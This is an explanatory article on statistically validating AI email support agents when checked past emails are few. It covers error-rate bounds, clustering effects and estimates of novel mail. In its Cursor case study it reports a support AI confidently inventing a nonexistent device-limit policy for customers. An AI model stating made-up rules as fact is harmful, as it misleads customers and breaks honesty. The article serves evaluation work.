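# Validating AI email support agents on rare and unseen cases when past data is limited

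## What an email support agent decides and why some mistakes go untested

An email support agent is an AI system that reads a customer's email and decides what to reply or do. It runs on a language model, a program that learned to produce text from a very large body of general writing, and has access to the company's rules and customer records. Validating an agent means gathering evidence about how often its decisions are right, preferably before it deals with real customers. Evaluators usually run the agent on old emails for which someone at the company has checked what the right decision was, and count its mistakes. These emails are called a past set.

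Sets of past emails tend to be small because a person has to check every email in them. Customers also keep writing about things no earlier customer wrote about.

As an example, an invented online shop sells kitchen appliances and receives 3,000 customer emails a month. Its past set contains 400 emails, about four days' worth. The agent made 8 errors on those 400, none of them serious. A serious error is a decision that costs money, makes a false promise, exposes private data or does something nobody can undo. The shop's staff also sorted the 400 into kinds, which are groups of emails that call for the same decision for the same reasons. They found 24 kinds that appeared exactly once. That number depends partly on who does the sorting. Someone who treats "parcel late" and "parcel late, customer moving house on Friday" as one kind will count fewer kinds that appear once than someone who separates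 them.

### From incoming email to decision

Suppose a customer writes that a blender arrived with a cracked jug and asks for a refund. Software matches the sender's address to an account. The language model then receives a single text containing the email, the shop's instructions, and descriptions of the tools it may use, such as one that fetches an order and one that issues a refund. The model first outputs a request to fetch the order. The software runs it and adds the result to the text, showing that the order was delivered six days ago and paid for by card. Next, the model outputs a request for the shop's rule on damaged goods, which allows a refund within 30 days if the customer sends a photo. The email didn't include a photo, so the agent sends a reply requesting one.

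The agent decides whether to answer the email, ask a question, take an action such as issuing a refund, or hand the email over to a person.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five such agents in use at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million customers. The model alternates between reasoning and tool use until it finishes the task, fails, or needs more from the customer. It transfers the conversation to a person when the situation falls outside its written routines, when it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or when it has low confidence in its reply. *ShopEase* (2026) describes a more rigid design in which every query passes through the same stages in the same order. The system runs a guardrail check, determines the customer's intent, consults the customer's records and then the company's policies, and decides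 whether to escalate or respond.

A model working in a loop may skip the record lookup, which a fixed sequence always includes. This happened at Nubank when the team moved an agent from the model GPT-4.1 to the newer GPT-5. GPT-4.1 had looked up the customer's data before replying, even without an explicit instruction. GPT-5 did so only after Gupta and colleagues added an instruction requiring it. So changing the model, instructions or tools can make an earlier test result out of date.

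An agent can make a mistake by deciding a case before asking for the information it needs. In *CirrusBench*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test from real cloud-service tickets and classified 3,307 replies, of which about 63% were solutions and about 15% were requests for more information. The language models they tested tended to close cases too early, without asking a necessary clarifying question. In the blender example, the agent would send a well-written email granting or refusing the refund without first asking for a photo.

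### Why an untested email may still be familiar

The model in the blender example doesn't need to have learned from the shop's old emails, because the company mostly gives the agent instructions rather than training it. At Nubank, staff turned the procedures they had written for human employees into ordered steps for the agent, and supplied template replies and tool descriptions. The first version of the card-delivery agent could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to a person. Later versions gained a written routine, access to delivery tracking and the ability to reissue a card. The best result was a 37-point rise in a satisfaction score based on how likely customers are to recommend the service. The paper mentions fine-tuning, which means further training the model on the company's own data, only as future work.

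Benchmarks also suggest that an agent can complete most tasks without learning from a company's past support cases. *τ-bench* (2024) gives the agent an invented company's written policy and a set of tools, which are its only access to the customer database. Later tests have followed this design, including *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version. On *J-tau*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 90.7% of the airline tasks, 84.5% of the retail tasks and 99.4% of the telecom tasks. Because the companies are invented, they have no support history that the model could have learned.

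A novel email, meaning one of a kind that does not occur in the past set, is untested but not necessarily unfamiliar to the model. The shop may never have had a customer whose parcel went to a deceased relative's address, but the model's training text very likely included many letters about similar troubles. This gives limited reason for optimism about novel emails. *τ-bench* uses tasks written so that the policy permits exactly one outcome, but a real customer can ask about something for which the company has no rule.

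### Known and unknown unknowns

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) applied Donald Rumsfeld's phrase "unknown unknowns" to the errors of predictive models. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) credits that paper with the distinction between known and unknown unknowns. It defines both as cases the model gets wrong, with low confidence for known unknowns and high confidence for unknown unknowns.

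Both papers deal with classifiers, programs that sort items into categories and attach a confidence score to each answer. A support agent may not give a score, so its behaviour has to stand in for one. Asking a question or handing over to a person shows some doubt, while simply answering or issuing the refund shows none. Handling a doubtful case takes only a few minutes of someone's time, whereas a confident wrong reply goes straight to the customer. For validation, it also matters whether anyone thought to test the case. If someone had, the error would be in the count and the shop could have fixed it.

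An ordinary check misses such cases partly because they are rare. Attenberg and colleagues give the example of a classifier that looks for hate speech on web pages. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any, and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages. To find one hateful page that the classifier passed as harmless, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 randomly chosen pages, including about 1,000 harmless ones wrongly flagged as hateful. Their solution was to pay people to look for errors the classifier made with high confidence.

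If one in 1,000 of the shop's emails is of some dangerous kind, the shop receives about three of them a month. A random sample of 400 emails has roughly a two-in-three chance of containing none.

Many mistakes also go untested because they are never discovered. A bank eventually hears about credit-card fraud because the cardholder complains, while a hateful page that was wrongly allowed may never be noticed. Errors in support email fall between these two cases. A customer who was promised too much will write again to collect, but one who was wrongly refused a refund may shop elsewhere, and the shop's records will show a closed case.

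Lakkaraju and colleagues trace unknown unknowns to a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the cases it handles later, including changes over time. In their example, a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence, because colour was enough to separate the animals in its training data. The example fits a support agent only loosely, because a general language model is trained on much more varied data. The gap is more often in the company's instructions, and the model can still produce a fluent answer when they don't cover a case.

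### Four cases that a past set covers unequally

The agent is easiest to validate on common emails. Dozens of the shop's 400 emails ask where a parcel is, and the agent's past performance on them is a fair guide to how it will handle similar emails next month, as long as the carrier and the rules stay the same.

Rare kinds of email that have already occurred are harder to judge. One of the shop's 24 single emails came from a customer who wanted an invoice reissued in a company's name after payment. The agent got it right, but that is only one success in one attempt. How a company chooses its past set can make the shortage worse. Yu and colleagues drew their tickets from the 20 most frequent service categories and kept only those that were resolved successfully. That is sensible for a benchmark that needs clear answers, but it leaves out rare categories and unsolved cases. A shop that picks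 its 400 from neatly closed tickets leaves out the same cases, perhaps without noticing.

Mistakes can also go untested when familiar elements appear in new combinations. The shop has a rule for late returns, a rule for gifts and a rule for orders paid by voucher. A customer might ask to return a gift bought with a voucher after the deadline. The agent has every rule it needs, and the past set may contain plenty of emails about each, but nobody has checked what the agent does when all three apply. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts about an order allow 1,024 combinations, more than twice the number of emails in the past set.

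Finally, some situations did not exist when the company collected its history, such as a product recall or a fault introduced by last night's website update. The shop's archive surely holds some long-standing kinds of email that happened to miss the 400, and checking more old mail would find those, but it would not find emails about a recall that has not happened yet. Emails about new situations also tend to arrive in bunches, because one event affects many customers at once, so the agent can send a wrong answer many times before anyone in the office sees it.

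### The Cursor case

The clearest public example dates from April 2025, when customers of Cursor, Anysphere's coding assistant, found that the software logged them out when they switched machines. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that one customer wrote to support and got a reply from "Sam", which said the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was an AI system, and the policy did not exist. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) quotes the invented rule as "one device per subscription as a core security feature". The customer posted the reply on Reddit, where others said they were cancelling. The company corrected the reply three hours later. A New York Times report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* mentions several customers, so at least a few people had received the false rule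 directly.

The actual problem was a technical fault. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register, cofounder Michael Truell wrote that the company had changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether this had caused the trouble. The cause appears to have been a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which events finish, and it showed up on slow connections. Truell also said that AI-assisted replies were the first filter for support email and that the company now labelled them.

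Anysphere could have replayed its older tickets beforehand by running the agent on them and recording what it would have done. Whether it did so is not public. The replay could not have included this question, because customers had not yet begun to lose their sessions in this way. An older email about login trouble might have looked similar, but its correct answer, perhaps a password reset, would have been wrong in April. No one could have written down the right explanation in advance either. The company was still looking for the cause when Truell first replied in public. The right decision at that point was to hand the email to a person or admit that the cause was unknown.

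The invented rule was also believable. Many software subscriptions limit the number of devices, which probably helps explain why the model produced the rule and why the customer took it seriously. The model's general familiarity with the subject is an advantage on most novel emails, but here it made the mistake harder to spot.

A tester who did not know the logouts were coming could still have asked the agent to explain some other nonexistent rule, and checked whether it described the rule as if it were real.

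### Who pays for a false promise

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer about refunds. After a grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, but Air Canada later refused the refund because its bereavement travel page ruled out claims after the trip. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

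Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used in this case, so nobody can tell from the decision whether a language model was involved. The ruling therefore does not support the reading in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), which groups the case with Cursor's as two systems that failed to recognise that they did not know the answer. The correct rule was already on the airline's website, so one test question about refunds after travel could have exposed the contradiction before Moffatt bought a ticket.

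## What a small set of past emails can prove

The agent made no serious error on the shop's 400 checked emails. An agent that makes a serious error on one email in 500 would have a 45% chance of the same result, so the shop can't conclude that serious errors never happen. It can only rule out high error rates, though a clean result on more emails would let it rule out lower ones.

### No serious errors in 400 emails

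Suppose the agent has a fixed probability p of making a serious error on any one email, and the 400 emails are a random sample of the shop's mail. The chance of getting through one email without a serious error is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n emails is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the error rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For 400 emails the exact answer is 0.746% and the shortcut gives 0.75%.

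At 3,000 emails a month, a 0.75% error rate would mean about 22 serious errors a month. The true number may well be zero, but if the agent's error rate were above 0.75%, there would have been less than a one-in-20 chance of seeing no serious errors in 400 emails.

The bound applies to all the shop's mail, with novel emails in whatever proportion they arrive. It does not limit the error rate on novel emails alone. If they make up a small enough share of the mail, the agent could get every one of them wrong and still stay under 0.75%. Estimating that share takes a separate calculation.

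Proving a lower rate of serious errors requires far more emails. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 emails without a serious error. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000, which is ten months of the shop's mail, or about 47,000 if the agent makes one serious error. A good agent can also fail the 30,000-email test through bad luck. Even if its true rate is one in 100,000, ten times better than required, it has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one serious error. Evaluators can extrapolate to rarer failures from smaller tests, but only by adding assumptions.

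### Eight errors in 400 emails

The agent also made 8 ordinary errors in the 400 emails, a rate of 2%. Another random 400 might have produced 5 errors or 12, so the shop needs a range of plausible rates, which it can calculate in several ways.

The textbook method, the normal approximation, treats the measured rate r as if it came from a bell curve and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where n is the number of emails. For the shop, this gives 2% plus or minus 1.37 percentage points. The method clearly fails when r is zero, because the margin is also zero and the shop would conclude from 400 emails that serious errors are impossible.

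Wilson's method includes every true error rate p within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the measured rate, where n is the number of emails tested. This margin depends on the true rate rather than the measured one, so it doesn't shrink to zero when the test finds no errors. The Clopper-Pearson method uses exact binomial probabilities and includes every rate at which a result as extreme as the observed one has at least a 2.5% chance. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a statement of how likely each error rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, 8 errors and 392 successes give a Beta(9, 393) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%.

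| Method | 8 errors in 400 | 0 serious errors in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.63% to 3.37% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.02% to 3.90% | 0% to 0.95% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.87% to 3.90% | 0% to 0.92% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 1.03% to 3.89% | 0.01% to 0.92% |

The last three methods give similar results, with the true error rate probably between 0.9% and 3.9%, or 26 to 117 errors a month. Their upper limits for serious errors are a little above 0.75% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the one-sided upper bound allows the full 5% at the upper end.

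Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations with known success rates. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated confidence even in small sets, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

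The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all success rates. The approximation is worst near 0% and 100%, and a usable support agent's success rate should be close to 100%. For an agent with a true error rate of exactly 2%, the binomial formula shows that the normal interval from 400 emails would contain the true rate in only 89.5% of samples, compared with 95.4% for Wilson's. In almost all the misses, the sample contains four errors or fewer and the whole interval falls below 2%, which makes the agent look more accurate than it is.

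Smaller samples make this much worse. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found that with fewer than 50 texts and high accuracy, the normal interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends Wilson's method for pass-or-fail results on 15 to 100 items. It advises against the popular bootstrap method, which resamples the observed results, because that method's intervals were overconfident in nearly every small-sample simulation.

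Wilson's interval is a good choice for the shop's 8 errors. The exact formula is still better for the serious errors, because a one-sided version of Wilson's method gives 0.67%, which is slightly too low.

### What sampling can guarantee about a language model

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same email can get a good reply today and a bad one tomorrow. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) isolated this randomness in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* by sampling replies to one fixed prompt from small open models. They used the Clopper-Pearson method to bound the probability of a harmful reply. In a series of experiments with a small computing budget, sampling found no harmful replies, yet the upper bounds ranged from about 4% to 28%. Working backwards through the formula, the 4% bound corresponds to about 95 sampled replies and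 the 28% bound to about 11.

Nazeri and colleagues also developed a method for computing a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply. Their program builds a tree of possible replies word by word, explores the branches that seem most likely to turn harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. The sum can't exceed the true probability, so the bound holds with certainty rather than at a confidence level. In one experiment the bound was about 2 in 100 trillion, which proved that harmful replies were possible even though sampling had found none.

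A lower bound like this can show only that a model is unsafe. To show that a model is safe, the shop needs an upper bound, which always comes with a confidence level and never reaches zero when it is based on sampling. The shop's upper bound of 0.75% covers more than one prompt. If staff drew the 400 emails at random and ran each one once, the bound accounts for variation both in which emails arrive and in how the model words its replies.

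### When 400 emails count for fewer

The formula (1 − p)^n multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the results are independent. Suppose a delivery van breaks down and 30 customers write about it. If the agent handles one of these emails correctly, it will probably handle the rest correctly too, so the 30 emails provide little more evidence than one would.

Anglin corrects for the same problem in texts by the same person with the design effect, 1 + ρ(B − 1). B is the average number of texts per person, and ρ measures how similar the results within one person's texts are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of texts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The same correction works for emails about one incident. If the shop's emails came in groups of four on average and ρ was 0.3, the design effect would be 1.9 and the 400 emails would count as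 about 210. The upper bound on serious errors would rise to 1.4%, or about 42 a month.

The shop can't measure ρ for serious errors because it hasn't seen any. A cautious evaluator would set ρ to 1 and count incidents instead of emails. With 100 incidents, the bound is about 3%. Spreading the sample over a year also helps, because 400 emails from four consecutive days are much more likely to share causes.

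Counting the agent's steps separately doesn't enlarge the sample either. Each step, such as looking up an order, reading a rule or writing a reply, depends on what came before it (*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, 2026). Five steps on each of 400 emails therefore don't provide 2,000 independent tests.

Running every email five times also produces 2,000 results, but the shop still has only 400 emails. Repeated runs on fixed prompts measure how much the model's output varies on those prompts, as *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit in its error estimates. If ρ between runs of the same email is 0.8, the design effect reduces the 2,000 results to the equivalent of about 476 independent ones, and no number of reruns can push that above 500. Reruns also add no kinds of email that were missing from the original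 400.

Reruns are still useful for finding unstable decisions. An email that the agent answers correctly four times out of five would usually pass a single test, but one in five customers sending it would get a wrong answer. Arawjo warns that averaging over runs hides this disagreement, so the shop should check the results for each email separately.

A past set also stops being a fair test once staff use it to correct the agent. Suppose they read the 8 wrong decisions, rewrite the agent's instructions and rerun the 400 emails until there are no errors. Zero errors in 400 would normally mean an error rate below 0.75%, but here the instructions were written to fit those same emails. The agent may have learned the shop's rule on damaged goods, or it may only have instructions that fit those eight customers, and the rerun can't show which.

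Choosing among versions has a similar effect even if nobody reads the errors. If 20 sets of instructions all had a true error rate of 2% and their errors were independent, there would be a 57% chance that the best of them made 3 errors or fewer on the 400 emails, a measured rate of at most 0.75%. Real versions of one agent tend to fail on the same emails, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

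The standard remedy is to hold back some emails for testing. The shop could use 200 to improve the instructions and save the other 200 for a final check. Emails about one incident should all go into the same half, just as Anglin recommends keeping each person's texts together. Otherwise, the final check will contain near-copies of emails that staff have already worked on. Testing on fewer emails gives a weaker bound, which is 1.5% if the agent makes no serious errors in 200 emails. If the agent fails the final check and staff fix the errors they saw, those 200 emails can't serve as a final check again. Checking more emails until the result looks good also invalidates the stated confidence, unless the shop set a suitable stopping rule beforehand.

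Finally, a claim about one category can be based only on the emails in that category. Suppose 30 of the 400 emails ask for refunds and the agent made no serious error on them. The upper bound on the serious-error rate for refunds is 9.5%, compared with 0.75% for all 400 emails. For the single email about reissuing an invoice in a company's name, the same formula gives 95%, so one success rules out only error rates above 95%. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and even a perfect score on 15 items leaves an upper bound of 18%.

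According to Anglin's planning figures, an evaluator needs 93 cases of the relevant type to measure an accuracy of about 95% to within 5 percentage points either way. If refunds make up 7.5% of the mail, the shop would have to check about 1,240 random emails to find that many. Searching the archive for refund emails would take less work, but adding them to the sample would overrepresent refunds in any estimate for the mail as a whole.

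### What a change of model does to earlier results

All these figures describe one agent. If the company replaces the underlying model, it can reuse the emails and the checked decisions, but the results no longer apply. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* argues that, for agents in general, the structure of a safety argument can remain valid when the model changes, but its probabilities have to come from fresh runs. At Nubank, even extensive testing on GPT-4.1 would not have revealed the missing record lookup on GPT-5.

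The shop can at least compare the two models on the same emails. Arawjo favours such paired comparisons, as do Bowyer and colleagues, because an email that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and the shared difficulty cancels out. Comparing the results email by email also shows changes that the error totals can hide. A new model that also makes 8 errors might have fixed six old ones and introduced six new ones, perhaps including a serious one.

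Small differences are also hard to confirm this way. If the new model fixes three old errors and introduces none, it may still be no better than the old one. With two equally accurate models, there is a one in eight chance that three differences would all favor the new one.

### The older argument from software reliability

Engineers faced the same arithmetic in the early 1990s, when computers were taking over critical functions in aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement of fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

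In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used the binomial model behind the zero-failure bound to calculate how much testing such a rate would require. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for one failure is more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

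A team can also fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward, but Littlewood and Strigini show that the gains come more and more slowly. In the test data of one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th and the 130th failure, from 289 to 1,054 time units, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and removing them improves the system less. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can provide confidence that it hasn't.

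Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives ten inputs a second and tests run no faster than real time, testing it against their aircraft target takes over a million years. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing takes 16 days. An email agent is closer to the slow system, because the shop receives about four emails an hour and a computer could run the agent on thousands of stored emails overnight.

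The shop's target of one serious error in 10,000 emails, or about one every three months, is also modest compared with the ultra-high reliability expected of aircraft. Fast testing doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to determine the right decision for each email. At two minutes an email, checking 30,000 takes 1,000 hours. The test emails must also resemble those the agent will receive, as Littlewood and Strigini require of any test meant to predict reliability in use. Collecting 30,000 new emails would take the shop about ten months. An archive could supply them sooner, but it may predate the shop's current products and rules.

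### How far prior knowledge can help

Besides test results, engineers can judge a system by what they know of its design, how similar systems have behaved and which actions it cannot take. Bayesian statistics can count this knowledge as evidence by including it in the prior.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability one can validate, but not enough to validate the highest levels. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before a system goes into operation. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although probably not in every case. Ashmore's argument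 might apply better to the shop, which needs far less reliability than an aircraft does.

If we assume before testing that all error rates are equally likely, then after 400 emails without a serious error, the chance that the next 400 also contain none is 401/801, or about 50%. For a month of 3,000 emails, it is 401/3,401, or about 12%. This assumption is too pessimistic because it treats an agent that ruins nine emails in ten as just as likely as one that ruins one in 1,000, while experience with current language models shows that the first is less likely.

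The shop can express a more favourable prior as a number of imaginary emails that the agent has already handled without a serious error. To bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000, the shop would need about 29,600 imaginary emails alongside the 400 real ones, so almost 99% of the evidence would come from what it believed before the test.

A less extreme example shows where a small test does help. Suppose the shop thinks it equally likely that the agent never makes serious errors or that it has a hidden flaw. If the flaw would cause a serious error in one email in 100, a test of 400 emails without a serious error raises the probability that the agent is sound from 50% to 98%. If the flaw would affect one email in 1,000, the probability rises only to 60%, and for one in 10,000, only to 51%. Combined with prior knowledge, a small test can therefore make a good case against frequent flaws,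 but it barely changes how likely the shop should think rare ones are.

So the case for a very low error rate depends on where the prior comes from. Bowyer and colleagues use one that doesn't favour any error rate over another, because the right prior is usually not reliably known and a poorly justified one biases the result. A supplier's benchmark scores or another company's good experience are weak support for a more favourable prior. An agent that works well at a bank, for example, has not been tested on the shop's rules for blenders. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to use results from one environment to predict reliability in the next.

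Knowledge of what the agent cannot do is much stronger. The shop could put a check in ordinary code between the agent and the payment system, so that no refund can exceed the price of the order. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how an arrangement like this can reduce the assessor's calculation to simple arithmetic. The true failure probability of a system is generally unknown, but its architecture determines the form of that probability.

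For example, suppose the agent attempts excessive refunds at a rate of 0.75%, and the shop's programmers are 99% sure that the check has no faults. If the agent's attempts are unrelated to faults in the check, the probability that an excessive refund goes through is at most 0.75% × 1%, or about one in 13,000. The shop would have met its target of one in 10,000 for this error with only 400 emails. It would still need evidence for the 99% figure, but programmers can inspect and test a few lines of code far more thoroughly than a language model. The check doesn't cover promises in the text of a reply, though, so it wouldn't stop an invented rule like Cursor's.

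## Estimating how much incoming mail will be of a new kind

A past set also contains evidence about the kinds of email it lacks. If many kinds turned up only once in the shop's 400 emails, a different 400 would have missed many of them, and the actual 400 have probably missed many others. Alan Turing's team worked out how to quantify this while breaking the German Enigma cipher, and his co-worker I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of incoming mail that will be of a new kind is the fraction of past emails that are the only one of their kind in the set.

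### Counting the kinds seen once

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) gives the example of someone who has seen zebras six times, elephants three times and a lion once. One of the ten sightings was of a species seen only once, so the estimated chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is 10%.

The shop's staff have sorted the 400 emails and found 24 kinds that appear only once. Dividing 24 by 400 gives an estimated 6% probability that the next email will be of a new kind. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. At 3,000 emails a month, the shop should expect about 180 of a new kind.

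We can see why this works by removing one email from the past set and treating it as if it had just arrived. It is novel if none of the other 399 is of the same kind, which means its kind appears only once in the full 400. Repeating this for every email gives 400 trials, 24 of which produce a novel email. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* that this leave-one-out procedure and the Good-Turing estimate are the same calculation.

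Algebra gives the same result. If a kind makes up a share p of all mail, the chance that n past emails miss it and the next email belongs to it is p(1 − p)^n. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected unseen share. The expected number of kinds seen once, divided by n, is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1). The two sums differ only in the exponent, because each trial compares an email with 399 others instead of 400, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. The excess is at most 1/n, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017), or a quarter of a percentage point for the shop.

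The figure of 180 counts individual emails, not kinds of email. If ten customers write about the same new fault, all ten emails are novel, because the sample of 400 contains nothing like them. Predicting the number of new kinds takes another formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate. It alternately adds and subtracts the numbers of kinds seen once, twice, three times and so on, each multiplied by a higher power of the ratio of future to past emails. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) describes this estimate as unstable when the forecast covers more emails than the sample did. For a month of the shop's mail, the ratio is 7.5. If 12 kinds appeared twice, the first two terms would be +180 and −675, so the total would depend on how a series of very large terms cancelled.

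### How far off the estimate could be

Chance affects the comparison in two ways. Another 400 emails would contain a different number of kinds seen once, and they would also leave a different share of the mail unseen. McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, proved limits on such variation that hold whatever the mix of kinds. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) combines their results into a limit on the distance between the estimate and the true unseen share. With N emails and an accepted failure probability g, the limit is

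1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/g)/N)

The 1/N term covers the small average error from leaving one email out. The multiplier is 1 + √2, rounded up. The 1 comes from variation in the unseen share and the √2 from variation in the estimate. With N = 400 and g = 0.05, the formula gives a margin of about 26 percentage points. The unseen share could therefore be anything from zero to 32%, or up to 950 emails a month. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take more than 10,000 checked emails.

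That margin has to hold for the least convenient mix of kinds anyone could invent, and the shop's error is probably much smaller. Rajaraman and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the mean squared error, in which F1 and F2 are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice:

(1/N) × [2F2/N + (F1/N)(1 − F1/N)]

The formula uses the average values of F1 and F2 over many samples, but the shop can substitute its own counts. If 12 kinds appeared twice, the typical error is 1.7 percentage points, and a rough 95% range is 6% plus or minus 3.3 points, or 80 to 280 novel emails a month. The shop can use this range to decide how many staff to keep on email.

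Rajaraman and colleagues also showed that no other formula can do much better in the worst case. For a large sample, the typical error of the Good-Turing estimate is at most about √(0.62/N), or 3.9 points for the shop, and no method can guarantee a typical error below about √(0.25/N), or 2.5 points.

Estimates based on counts of rare things can still be unreliable when the sample is very small. Vipulanandan and colleagues give an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers fall into six groups, three of which contain one answer each, so the estimated chance of a new answer is 20%. The true figure in their constructed example is 21%, but one more or one fewer single-answer group would have moved the estimate by almost 7 percentage points. They propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards 50%, more strongly when single-answer groups make up most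 of the sample. With their settings, it would raise the shop's 6% to at most 6.4%, so it makes little practical difference at 400 emails.

A small estimate is less trustworthy than a moderate one. If every kind of email in the past set appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, though a few in every 1,000 incoming emails could easily be of a new kind. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that, without assumptions about the mix of kinds, no method can guarantee an error that is small relative to the unseen share, however large the sample.

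### How common a single missing kind could be

An unseen share of 6% might consist of 60 kinds that each make up 0.1% of the mail, or of a few much more common ones. A single unseen kind that makes up 1.5% of the mail would mean 45 emails a month, and the agent might get all of them wrong for the same reason.

*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) gives an upper bound on how much of the mail the most common kind missing from a sample could make up. For a sample of 400 emails, the bound at 95% confidence is about 1.75% of the mail, or 52 emails a month. If that bound holds and unseen kinds make up 6% of the mail, the sample must have missed at least four kinds.

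The zero-failure bound of 0.75% from the previous section holds only for a kind that the shop names before looking at the sample, such as emails about product recalls. Here the shop is asking about whichever kind turns out to be missing, and when there are many possible kinds, it is more likely that a fairly common one is missing by chance. The traditional remedy is to divide the 5% failure probability by the number of possible kinds, which would raise the bound to about 2.5% with 1,000 kinds. An evaluator rarely knows how many kinds exist, but Painsky's bound doesn't depend on that number.

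Because the bound depends only on the sample size, the shop can also use it to plan how many emails to sample. It would need about 1,660 to be 95% confident of having seen every kind that makes up at least 0.5% of the mail, or 15 emails a month.

Emails often raise several matters at once, such as a late parcel and a wrong invoice. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, developed bounds for data where each sampled item can belong to several categories. They proved that when the number of categories has no limit, no useful bound can depend on the sample size alone, so their bound also uses the average number of categories per item. For the shop, the bound is about 1.8% (54 emails a month) if every email raises one topic and 1.9% (58 emails a month) if the average is two.

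Neither bound limits the total amount of novel mail. Hundreds of missing kinds could each stay well below 1.75% of the shop's mail and together still make up a large part of it.

### Blind-spot mass and total error

Because one example of a kind is only slightly better evidence than none, *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the unseen share to include kinds with too few examples. An evaluator chooses a threshold τ, and the blind-spot mass is the total probability of kinds that appear fewer than τ times in the sample. At τ = 1, it equals the unseen share. At τ = 2, it also includes kinds seen once, and Good-Turing methods estimate their combined share from the kinds seen twice. If 12 kinds appeared twice in the shop's sample, accounting for 24 emails, raising τ from 1 to 2 would increase the blind-spot mass from 6% to 12%.

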